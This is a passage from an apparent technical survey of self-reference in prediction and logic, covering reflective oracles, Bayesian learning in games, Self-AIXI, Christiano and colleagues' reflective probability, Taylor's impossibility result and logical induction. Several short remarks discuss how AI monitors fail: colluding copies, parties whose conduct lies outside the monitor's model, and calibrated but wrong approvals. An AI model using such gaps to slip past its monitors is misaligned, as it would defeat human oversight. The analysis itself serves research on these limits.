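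To meet this condition in general, a class of strategies must be a fixed point, meaning that it contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also of this form. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks the property. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing best responses can go on indefinitely. Each addition changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, and the new ones may be missing as well.

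Leike and colleagues found a large class of this kind in 2016. It consists of all strategies that a machine can carry out with a given reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. The class contains the mixture of all its strategies, so players can use that mixture as their beliefs. It also contains their best responses. A machine with the oracle can estimate each action's value as precisely as needed, and when two actions might be exactly tied, it uses the oracle to compare them, as Fallenstein and colleagues' players do.

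John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet a set of reasonable conditions together. One condition, purity, requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised strategy makes reasonably likely. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class violates purity. They consider a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the t-th machine in a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere in the list, so there is a step at which it takes an action this strategy would never take. The solution therefore depends on giving up fixed answers, as the oracle does.

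Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle. If the payoffs in matching pennies vary by small random amounts from a continuous range, the two actions almost never have exactly equal expected payoffs. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, but if they don't, each could exploit the other's predictable choices. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make ties exact through the way it completes machines that never halt. This answers the objection mathematically, but real payoffs may not tie exactly.

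### Learning to play, and failing to

Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies immediately to a known game repeated forever, provided every player knows the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues gave a full proof and found that the players don't need to know this. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require randomising.

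Bayesian players who don't know what game they are playing may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second could win far more by responding to the pattern. But each player's prior assigns a high probability to never getting a reward again if they depart from the routine. Neither departs from it, so neither discovers that this belief is false. Their forecasts of what actually happens still become accurate.

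Thompson sampling avoids this trap through exploration. A player draws one possible environment at random, according to current beliefs, and acts optimally for it long enough to cover most of the future reward that matters, then draws again. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1. They don't need to know at the start that other players exist. The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may still respond badly to new ones.

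### Predicting one's own actions

An agent can also predict its own later actions instead of planning them. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that its later actions will follow its model of itself. Their analysis required the self-model to cover the agent's actual strategy, but they did not construct a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class meets this requirement, because choosing actions in this way requires only the self-model, a model of the environment and the oracle. The self-model then dominates the agent's actual strategy. They note remaining gaps in a proof that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally.

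Meulemans and colleagues extend self-prediction to agents whose hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent. An agent's own choice is then evidence about how similar agents will choose. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs multiplied by three, suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability q. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting has q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better if q is above 3/4. Two identical copies would cooperate, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues' players always defect because they consider only what their actions cause.

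Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about its similarity to others. Reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' real similarities requires further conditions. They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours universes with similar agents, since these take less code to describe. Similarity makes cooperation easier, but it is a drawback in monitors that are supposed to check each other. If two copies of a monitor approve the same file, the second approval adds little evidence.

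### What a self-including monitor would need

The game results require everyone to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to meeting it. The assumption is more plausible when a single agent predicts itself and its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues replace the oracle with a Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same inductor. Their approach therefore also relies on a shared method of prediction.

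Suppose a monitor uses a limit computable oracle, but the party it judges has an oracle that encodes a string no program can compute even in the limit. If that party chooses its actions by following the string, its strategy is outside the monitor's class, and the monitor's beliefs contain no grain of truth about it. Kusum's theorem on partial rules still applies because it covers every string. The monitor can learn any computable rule that the party's conduct obeys, but it has no guarantee of learning the rest of that conduct.

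Accurate prediction also does not show that a verdict is right. A monitor that forecasts a 95 per cent chance of approving a leaked document may be perfectly calibrated even though approving it would be a mistake. If the monitor approves each document with exactly the probability it forecasts, any forecast it makes will be correct. To judge whether its approvals are acceptable, it needs a standard other than its own expected behaviour.

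No one can run the ideal predictor either. Even with a limit computable oracle, a program must stop at some stage without knowing how accurate its forecasts are. If it chooses that stage by a computable rule, the result is an ordinary computable predictor. Another program with the predictor's code and enough time to run it can then generate a string on which the predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 0.6, so the predictor's total log loss grows by more than 0.7 bits at every step.

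## A probabilistic truth predicate and its limits

Reflective oracles answer questions about what machines will output. The same kind of fixed point exists for logic, where it assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences that mention those probabilities.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved this in 2013, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They found Kripke's gaps unsatisfying. According to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a language with gaps has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences stay undefined. Besides the paradoxes, many properties that matter for self-reference end up without a truth value. The four thought little would be lost by giving some sentences a probability between 0 and 1, since people already have to treat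 most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

### Coherent distributions

Let T be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic and can describe the real numbers. Let Pr(A) be the probability, from 0 to 1, that a distribution gives to the sentence A. The distribution is coherent over T if it meets three conditions:

1. Every theorem of T has probability 1.
2. Sentences that T proves equivalent have the same probability.
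3. Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B), for all A and B.

A distribution Pr is coherent exactly when it is a weighted mixture of complete theories that extend T. A complete theory is consistent and contains each sentence or its negation. Given a coherent Pr, we can draw a complete theory at random by going through all the sentences in a fixed order. For each sentence A, if T and the sentences chosen so far imply A or "not A", we add the one they imply. Otherwise, we add A with its conditional probability given the sentences chosen so far, and add "not A" if A is not chosen. The finished theory contains any given sentence A with probability Pr(A).

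### The reflection principle

To let sentences mention these probabilities, we add a symbol P to the language, so that P⟨A⟩ stands for the probability of A. Coherence alone does not connect P to the distribution. T does not constrain P, so a coherent distribution can have Pr(A) = 1 and also give probability 1 to "P⟨A⟩ = 0". We call a distribution "certain" of a sentence if it gives the sentence probability 1.

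The obvious requirement is that if a ≤ Pr(A) ≤ b, for rational numbers a and b, the distribution is certain that a ≤ P⟨A⟩ ≤ b. No coherent distribution can meet it. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that states that its own probability is below 0.5:

G ↔ P⟨G⟩ < 0.5.

If Pr(G) is at least 0.5, the distribution must assign probability 1 to the statement that P⟨G⟩ is at least 0.5. That statement implies that G is false, so Pr(G) = 0, which is a contradiction. If Pr(G) is below 0.5, there is a rational number b between Pr(G) and 0.5, and the distribution must assign probability 1 to the statement that P⟨G⟩ is at most b. That statement implies G, so Pr(G) = 1, which is also a contradiction.

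Christiano and his colleagues replaced the closed intervals with open ones. Their probabilistic reflection principle states that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < P⟨A⟩ < b) = 1.

They proved that for any consistent theory T in the language without P, some distribution over the language with P is coherent over T and satisfies this principle for every sentence, including those that contain P. The result would be trivial if the principle covered only sentences without P, because we could pick one complete theory extending T, give its sentences probability 1 and their negations probability 0, and interpret P accordingly.

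The principle also works in reverse. If the distribution assigns any positive probability to "a ≤ P⟨A⟩ ≤ b", then Pr(A) is between a and b. Otherwise Pr(A) would be below a or above b, and by the principle the distribution would assign probability 1 to P⟨A⟩ being outside that range too.

MIRI described the theorem as a "loophole" in Tarski's result. How much P resembles a truth predicate depends on T. If T contains all the truths of the language without P, the distribution gives each such truth A probability 1 and, for any number below 1, is certain that P⟨A⟩ exceeds it. If T is only Peano arithmetic, a reflective distribution can give probability 0 to a truth that T cannot prove. In either case the T-schema fails for the full language. An earlier mailing-list post, *self-referential probability theory*, credits Matthias Heger with noticing that one cannot infer P⟨A⟩ = 1 from A, or P⟨A⟩ =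 0 from "not A", which blocks the most direct version of the liar.

### Why such a distribution exists

The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, as the existence proof for reflective oracles does. It applies the theorem to the space of distributions that are coherent over T in the language with P. This space is compact, and it is convex because a weighted average of coherent distributions is coherent.

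Each distribution Q has a set of reflection statements, which contains "a < P⟨A⟩ < b" whenever a < Q(A) < b. The rule assigns to Q the set F(Q) of all coherent distributions that are certain of these statements. A distribution that belongs to its own assigned set satisfies the reflection principle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if three further conditions hold:

- **F(Q) is never empty.** Any finite number of reflection statements require only that finitely many values of P lie in certain intervals. T allows this because it says nothing about P. By the compactness theorem, some complete theory contains T and all of Q's reflection statements. The distribution that gives probability 1 to everything in that theory belongs to F(Q).
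- **F(Q) is closed and convex.** If two distributions are certain of a statement, so is any weighted average of them, and the same goes for limits.
- **The graph of F contains its limit points.** Suppose Q₁, Q₂ and so on converge to Q, and members S₁, S₂ and so on of their assigned sets converge to S. If a < Q(A) < b, then a < Qₙ(A) < b for all large enough n, so Sₙ is certain that a < P⟨A⟩ < b. In the limit, S is certain of it too.

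The last condition needs strict inequalities, as it did for reflective oracles. A closed interval ending at b could contain the limit Q(A) but none of the values that approach it from above.

### The sentence G and its relatives

With open intervals, G no longer causes a contradiction. If Pr(G) were below 0.5, the distribution would assign probability 1 to the statement that P⟨G⟩ is below 0.5, and therefore to G. If Pr(G) were above 0.5, it would assign probability 0 to G. Both results contradict the assumed value of Pr(G), so Pr(G) must be exactly 0.5.

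The distribution then assigns probability 1 to P⟨G⟩ being within any given positive distance of 0.5, for example between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But the principle doesn't apply to intervals that have 0.5 as an endpoint. The statement that P⟨G⟩ is below 0.5 is G itself, so it has probability 0.5, as does the statement that P⟨G⟩ is 0.5 or more. A reflective oracle has to randomize its answer to a query about the liar machine, whereas Pr(G) is a fixed number, and the distribution leaves open only whether that number is below 0.5.

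The same argument applies to other thresholds. A sentence that states that its own probability is below 0.3 is assigned a probability of exactly 0.3. The distribution assigns probability 0.3 to the claim that the sentence's probability is below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it is 0.3 or slightly more.

A probabilistic truth-teller can have several possible values. In a blog post that grew out of a workshop, qmaurmann (2014) looked for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to analyse "This sentence is probably true". Let H be the sentence "The probability of H is above 0.5". If Pr(H) is above 0.5, the reflection principle requires the distribution to assign H probability 1, so Pr(H) = 1. If Pr(H) is below 0.5, the same reasoning gives Pr(H) = 0. The principle also allows Pr(H) to be exactly 0.5.

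Each of the three values occurs in some reflective distribution. We can show this by repeating the Kakutani argument using only distributions in which Pr(H) has the chosen value. For the value 1, the reflection statements include "P⟨H⟩ > 0.9", which implies H. The value 0 works similarly. For 0.5, the reflection statements put P⟨H⟩ extremely close to 0.5 but don't determine which side of 0.5 it is on, so an equal mixture of the two possibilities gives H probability 0.5.

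| What the sentence states about its own probability | Possible values of Pr |
|---|---|
| It is below 0.5 (G) | 0.5 |
| It is below 1 (E) | 1 |
| It is above 0.5 (H) | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| It is exactly 1 (K) | 0 or 1 |

K is the counterpart of Henkin's sentence, which states its own provability and is provable by Löb's theorem. K can have probability 0, so the direct probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. Löb's proof relies on the fact that if a theory proves A, it also proves that it proves A. But a reflective distribution can assign probability 1 to A without assigning probability 1 to the statement that P⟨A⟩ = 1, as E shows.

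### Certain of a falsehood

E states that its own probability is below 1. If Pr(E) were below 1, a reflective distribution would assign probability 1 to the statement that P⟨E⟩ is below some rational number less than 1, and hence to E. This is a contradiction, so Pr(E) = 1 and E is false. Every reflective distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to at least one false statement about itself.

This limits the value of the soundness claim. For each sentence A, the distribution is certain of "If P⟨A⟩ = 1, then A". If Pr(A) = 1, the distribution is certain of A and therefore of the whole statement. If Pr(A) is below 1, it is certain that P⟨A⟩ is below 1, which also makes it certain of the statement. In particular, it is certain that it does not give probability 1 to 0 = 1. A consistent theory cannot prove the corresponding claims about its own proofs. But the distribution is also certain of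 the soundness claim for E, which is false because P⟨E⟩ is really 1 and E is really false.

No contradiction arises because, in the complete theories in the mixture, P⟨E⟩ is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. The distribution gives probability 1 to "For some whole number n, P⟨E⟩ is at most 1 − 1/n", which follows from E. Yet for each particular ordinary n, it also gives probability 1 to "P⟨E⟩ is greater than 1 − 1/n".

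*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes this as a failure of the Gaifman condition and credits Hannes Leitgeb with noticing it. The condition requires that, as n grows, the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has a property approaches the probability that some number has it. Here the probability is 0 for every n, but the probability that some number has the property is 1. The same pattern appears in the procrastination paradox, where an agent is certain that someone will press the button but never presses it.

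### Taylor's impossibility result

The reflection principle describes the distribution from outside. One might hope that the distribution could also give the principle some probability. Let R be the sentence that states two things:

- P is coherent over T.
- For every sentence A and all rational a and b, if a < P⟨A⟩ < b, then P⟨a < P⟨A⟩ < b⟩ = 1.

Jessica Taylor proved that no coherent distribution that satisfies the reflection principle from outside gives R a positive probability. The sentence E leads to a short proof:

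1. Assume R, and suppose that P⟨E⟩ is below 1. Some rational number b lies between them.
2. The second part of R then gives P⟨P⟨E⟩ < b⟩ = 1.
3. By coherence, P⟨P⟨E⟩ < 1⟩ = 1. This is the probability of E, so P⟨E⟩ = 1, a contradiction.
4. So R implies that P⟨E⟩ = 1, which means that R implies "not E".
5. T can carry out this argument, so Pr(R) is at most Pr(not E).
6. The reflection principle gives Pr(E) = 1, so Pr(not E) = 0 and Pr(R) = 0.

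Earlier work had shown only that such a distribution cannot assign R probability 1. Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein had hoped that it could still give R a small positive probability. The distribution could then condition on R, keeping only the complete theories that contain it, and repeat the process to gain more self-trust. *self-referential probability theory* had expressed a similar hope that a system could learn about itself and so climb Tarski's hierarchy over time. Taylor's result rules out the plan for this version of the principle.

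Taylor also reported, without a written proof, that a coherent distribution can be certain of R if it does not satisfy the principle from outside. By step 4, it would then be certain that P⟨E⟩ = 1 and that E was false. Its actual probability for E would be 0, so its certainty about its own accuracy would be badly mistaken.

A margin of error helps with one sentence at a time. For any particular A, a and b, and any particular rational ε above 0, a reflective distribution is certain of

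if a < P⟨A⟩ < b, then P⟨a − ε < P⟨A⟩ < b + ε⟩ > 1 − ε.

If Pr(A) is outside the range from a to b, the "if" part has probability 0. Otherwise Pr(A) is strictly inside the wider interval, so the statement that P⟨A⟩ is inside it too has probability 1. A second use of the reflection principle then gives probability 1 to the claim that this statement has a probability above 1 − ε.

It is less clear whether the distribution could be certain of a single statement that covers all A, a and b. In the comments on Taylor's result, one participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible for small enough ε, but did not remember the details. Another comment proposed a liar-like sentence built from a function with no approximate fixed point, with the caveat that the argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. A further suggestion was to let the margin depend on the sentence.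 None of these claims comes with a full proof.

### A distribution that a formula defines

One early reader of the theorem objected that nobody had shown the distribution to be definable in the language, and suspected that the construction tacitly used a metalanguage. The symbol P only names the distribution, and Kakutani's theorem shows in set theory, outside the language, that a suitable distribution exists, much as Kripke's least fixed point exists outside the language it interprets.

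*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a 2015 post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, answers this objection. It replaces the symbol P with a formula D of the original language. D defines a coherent distribution that satisfies the reflection principle for D itself.

The difficulty is that T may now prove things about P's replacement. If T proved that D gives some sentence a probability below 0.2, then no coherent distribution could be certain that D gives it 0.7. Some of the sets in the Kakutani argument would be empty. The solution is to define D so that T can prove almost nothing about it:

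1. Search for a proof in T that D does not have some finite list of values. If there is one, give D the values on that list, and 0 for every other sentence.
2. If there is no such proof, let D be a fixed point of the rule used in the Kakutani argument.

Suppose T ruled out some list. Step 1 would then give D the values on the first list ruled out. T could prove which proof came first, and therefore that D has those values, which contradicts the proof ruling them out. A consistent T therefore rules out no list. By compactness, every possible set of reflection statements about D is consistent with T, so a fixed point exists and step 2 selects one. Step 1 works like the program that does the opposite of a monitor's prediction, but its purpose here is to ensure that T proves no prediction about D.

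Selecting a fixed point this way requires set theory, but a second version uses only a halting oracle. It starts with a theory stating that a new symbol names a coherent distribution with the required reflection property. It then extends that theory to a complete one, one sentence at a time, using the oracle to check whether each addition is consistent. The complete theory places A's probability in narrowing rational intervals, and the distribution's value for A is the real number they converge to. Anything computable with a halting oracle is limit computable, so this distribution is too.

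No coherent distribution over a theory such as Peano arithmetic is computable. If a program could estimate Pr(A) to any accuracy, it could refine the estimate until it ruled out either 0 or 1. The program could then sort all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do.

The construction makes a definable distribution less useful for its main purpose. An agent would want T to help it reason about the distribution, but by design T proves almost nothing about it. T also cannot prove that D is both coherent and reflective, because the distribution would then assign this probability 1, contrary to Taylor's result. The post leaves open whether a definable reflective distribution can be coherent over a theory that proves useful facts about it. One commenter was less worried, because a distribution that does not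 assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself could learn such facts by conditioning on observations.

### Caie's case for incoherence

Philosophers have studied the same conflict as a question about rational belief. Probabilism is the view that a rational person's credences, or degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability. Introspection requires that if your credence in A is at least some number, you are certain that it is, and if it is not, you are certain that it is not. The argument about G with closed intervals shows that nobody can satisfy both. Christiano and his colleagues weakened introspection. Michael Caie used the conflict to argue against probabilism in his 2013 article "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence".

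Caie also argued that the standard defences of probabilism fail for self-referential sentences. One defence holds that credences should be accurate, meaning close to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth value, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. This reasoning assumes that the facts don't depend on the credences.

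The most accurate credences in G and "not G" are incoherent. Suppose your credence in G is x and your credence in "not G" is y. If x is below 0.5, G is true and your total inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is more than 0.25. If x is 0.5 or more, G is false and the total is x² + (1 − y)². The smallest possible total is 0.25, at x = 0.5 and y = 1. These credences add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so they are incoherent. The most accurate coherent credences are 0.5 for each, with a total inaccuracy of 0.5.

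Using accuracy this way rewards people for changing the facts to suit their credences. Let G′ state "Your credence in 'Snow is white' is above 0.9, and your credence in G′ is below 0.5". If you are certain that snow is white, G′ behaves like G and your inaccuracy is at least 0.25. If you lower your credence in "Snow is white" to 0.9, G′ is false. With credence 0 in G′ and 1 in its negation, your total inaccuracy is then only 0.1², or 0.01. The accuracy rule would therefore require you to doubt that snow is white for reasons unrelated to snow. This suggests that the rule is at fault, not probabilism.

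Campbell-Moore examined Caie's modified arguments in a separate reply in 2015. Her own theory offers another response, which changes how we state introspection.

### Kripke's method with ranges of probability

One could avoid the conflict by banning self-referential probability statements. Campbell-Moore rejects this because both usual methods also ban harmless statements. One uses a hierarchy of languages, which would split a person's credence into a separate notion for each level. The other treats "the probability that" as an operator, like "not", that attaches to one sentence at a time. Neither can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which generalises over all of Billy's beliefs. She also notes that claims about credence, like Jones's and Nixon's remarks about truth, can become self-referential by accident.

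Campbell-Moore instead extends Kripke's construction to a collection of possible worlds. Each world has a probability measure over the worlds, which represents what the agent believes there. At every stage, the construction evaluates each sentence at each world:

- "The probability of A is at least r" becomes true at a world if the worlds where A is already true have a total probability of at least r.
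- It becomes false if the worlds where A is already false have a total probability of more than 1 − r.
- Otherwise it stays undefined.

Suppose three worlds each have probability 1/3, and A is true at the first, false at the second and undefined at the third. Then the sentence "The probability of A is at least 0.3" is true, and the same sentence with 0.7 is false. With 0.5 it is undefined, because its truth value depends on the third world. The other rules are Kleene's strong ones, so the process is monotone and reaches a least fixed point.

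Her main example is an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws one ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent gives blue and red probability 1/2 each. We can then compare four sentences, where π states that its own probability is below 1/2:

| Sentence | Probability if the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|
| The ball is blue | 1/2 |
| κ: The ball is blue, or the probability of κ is below 1/2 | 1/2 |
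| The ball is blue, or π | From 1/2 to 1 |
| π | From 0 to 1 |

The second sentence, κ, refers to its own probability but is still grounded. It is true at the blue world because the ball is blue there. That alone makes κ's probability at least 1/2, so the second half of κ is false at the red world, and so is κ. The construction never settles π, so π gets no particular probability.

Campbell-Moore closes off the construction, as Kripke did, to restore classical logic. She also restates introspection with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of A is at least r, the agent is certain of that, and if it is true that the probability is not at least r, the agent is certain of that too. This version holds whenever each world's measure is certain of itself, as in the urn example. It does not constrain π, because neither claim about π's probability counts as true. The agent therefore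 knows all its settled probabilities but may not know which ones are unsettled. Kripke's truth predicate has the same difficulty expressing its own gaps.

The ranges also avoid the failure of the Gaifman condition. Their upper and lower ends both satisfy the condition if each world's measure is countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their probabilities. But the ranges do not always follow classical logic. If λ is a liar sentence, the lower end for "λ or not λ" is 0, and the upper end for "λ and not λ" is 1. A reflective distribution assigns these sentences probabilities 1 and 0, as any coherent distribution must.

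### Calculi for type-free probability

A third approach is to look for axioms that any credence in such a language should satisfy. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) formulates two systems for type-free probability, which applies to sentences that mention probability. In both, the logic is classical and every sentence has a single probability.

The first, RKf, contains a theory of the rational numbers and the usual laws of finitely additive probability, such as the law that the probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A. It also has the rule that if RKf proves A, it can prove that A has probability 1. It does not assume that whatever has probability 1 is true, because that assumption and the rule would together produce a version of the liar paradox. RKf resembles the truth theory FS in this respect.

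RKf is safe. All its theorems hold under an interpretation based on the ordinary whole numbers, and it proves nothing new about mathematics. But it is incompatible with most principles of self-knowledge:

| Proposed axiom | Consistent with RKf? |
|---|---|
| If A has probability 1, it is certain that it does | No |
| If A has probability below 1, it is certain that it does | No |
| If it is certain that A has probability below 1, it does | No |
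| If it is certain that A has probability 1, it does | Yes |

The first result uses a sentence λ stating that its own probability is not 1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the proposed axiom, it is certain that λ has probability 1, and therefore certain that λ is false. So λ has probability 0, which is a contradiction. Therefore λ does not have probability 1. This is what λ states, so we have proved λ, and by the rule it has probability 1, which is again a contradiction. This last step applies the rule to a sentence proved using the proposed axiom. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, the proof therefore leaves open whether the principle could hold in a model of RKf without being an axiom.

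A consistent theory S that extends RKf also cannot prove that everything it proves has probability 1, even though the rule guarantees each instance of this claim. Suppose S proved the claim, and let φ state that S proves φ and φ does not have probability 1. S could then refute φ, so by the rule it could prove that φ has probability 0. From this, S could prove that it does not prove φ, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules this out for a consistent S.

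The second system, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition. It is consistent and its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent, for the same reason as FS. Cieśliński and colleagues regard this as almost as bad as inconsistency and recommend RKf for further work. Campbell-Moore can keep the Gaifman condition without this problem because she allows ranges of probabilities, whereas RKσ requires a single probability for every sentence.

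RKf also conflicts with a principle that many philosophers have accepted as a law of rational belief: given that your credence in A is a, your credence in A should be a. Bas van Fraassen thought this uncontroversial. Let λ state that its own probability is below 1. If "λ has probability 1" had positive probability, the principle would make λ certain given that statement, although the two are incompatible. So "λ has probability 1" has probability 0. Since it is equivalent to "not λ", λ has probability 1. RKf proves this, so by the rule "λ has probability 1" must also have probability 1, which is a contradiction.

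A reflective distribution keeps most of this principle if we replace exact values with open intervals. If Pr(A) is strictly between a and b, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P⟨A⟩ being between them, so conditioning on this leaves Pr(A) unchanged. The principle fails only when the condition depends on whether P⟨A⟩ lies above or below the exact value of Pr(A). For example, conditioning on P⟨G⟩ being at least 0.5 lowers the probability of G from 0.5 to 0.

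Van Fraassen's best-known principle is that your credence in A today should be a, given that your credence in A tomorrow will be a. Critics object that by tomorrow you might have taken a drug that makes you confident you can fly. Cieśliński and colleagues add a logical problem. If an agent obeys this principle and the laws of RKf, and its credences will stay the same, it cannot be certain that they will stay the same.

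The main argument for trusting later credences is that anyone who doesn't trust them can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine the objection that this argument assumes people are certain of their own credences. They find that the objection's success depends on whether people without that certainty are known to act reliably on their credences.

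## Logical induction: trusting one's later judgement

No program can compute a coherent distribution over arithmetic, so a monitor that runs can at best approach one over time. Its probabilities will change as it does more calculation, even if it observes nothing new. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that revises its probabilities this way. The paper proves that the program's estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate, and that its current probabilities come to match what it expects its later ones to be.

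Ordinary probability theory does not allow such revisions. Suppose A states that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A is true, arithmetic proves it, so a coherent distribution must assign A the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2. Yet for someone who has not calculated the digit, 10 per cent is a more sensible probability. A proof search such as DupocBot's also has no result between finding a proof and not finding one. *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to assess the statements that such a search leaves open.

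### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in the sentence A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, a program sets the price Pₙ(A) at which anyone can buy or sell a share. A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

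A trader is a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including today's. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The size of each order must depend continuously on the prices, so a small enough change in a price changes the order only slightly.

Until a theorem settles a sentence, nobody knows what a share in it is worth. A trader's holdings therefore have a separate value in each world that is plausible on day n. A plausible world makes each sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with all the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently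 computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by $0.50 a day forever, and the market fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "B or C" but can neither prove nor refute either sentence alone. A trader who buys ten shares in B at $0.20 and ten in C at $0.30 pays $5. Once "B or C" is a theorem, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. But a trader who buys and resells 10 shares at a profit, then 100, then 1,000 and so on does not exploit the market, because its possible losses grow without limit.

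### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The algorithm's central step is easiest to see with one trader and one sentence. At price x the trader would buy s(x) shares, where a negative number means it would sell. The algorithm adjusts the price to x + s(x), limited to the range from 0 to 1. A fixed point is a price that this adjustment leaves unchanged. If the trader buys at a fixed point, the price must be 1, and if it sells, the price must be 0. The trader can't profit in either case, because it is buying shares at $1 or selling them for nothing.

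| Shares the trader buys at price x | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| 0.7 − x | 0.7 |
| 1, whatever the price | 1 |
| 1 if x is below 0.7, otherwise −1 | None |
| x − 0.5 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

The third trader breaks the continuity rule, which is why no price works against it. For continuous traders and any finite number of sentences, a fixed point is guaranteed by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves some point unchanged.

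The full algorithm has to hold off infinitely many traders at once:

1. It lists all the efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit places no order.
2. For each trader and each whole-number budget b, it makes a copy whose orders it scales down, so that the copy's net worth cannot fall below −b dollars in any plausible world.
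3. It combines these copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The kth trader joins on day k, and its copy with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. It searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

The search in step 4 always succeeds because rational prices close enough to a fixed point are sufficient. The firm trades only finitely many sentences each day, so a program can check each list.

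The firm's total gain can therefore never exceed $1. Suppose some trader exploited the market. Its copy with a large enough budget would also exploit the market, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The other copies could cost the firm at most $2 in total, because the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b is 2. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

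### Ahead of the proofs

Many properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion, because a trader could profit from a market that lacked them. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, gaining at least $0.20 each time. The limiting prices form a coherent distribution, in which theorems have probability 1. A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

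Prices can also become accurate long before the proofs are found. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, even though the proofs may be very long. If the prices stayed too low, a trader could keep making a profit by buying a share, waiting for the proof and buying another.

This gives a logical inductor a limited way around Gödel's second theorem. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. Each of these statements is a theorem, though checking all possible proofs may take far longer than n days. But an inductor based on Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of the unrestricted statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", because the theory can neither prove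 nor refute it.

The same gap appears when a program runs forever but the theory cannot prove it. The inductor comes to expect that the program will not stop within f(n) steps, but does not become certain that it will never stop. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method with coherent limiting probabilities can avoid this in general, because none can become certain of every universal statement whose instances are all true.

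### Reporting its own prices

A specific program computes a logical inductor's prices, so we can write statements about them in arithmetic. "The price of φ on day 1,000 is between 0.6 and 0.8" is an ordinary mathematical statement, and the inductor assigns it a price too.

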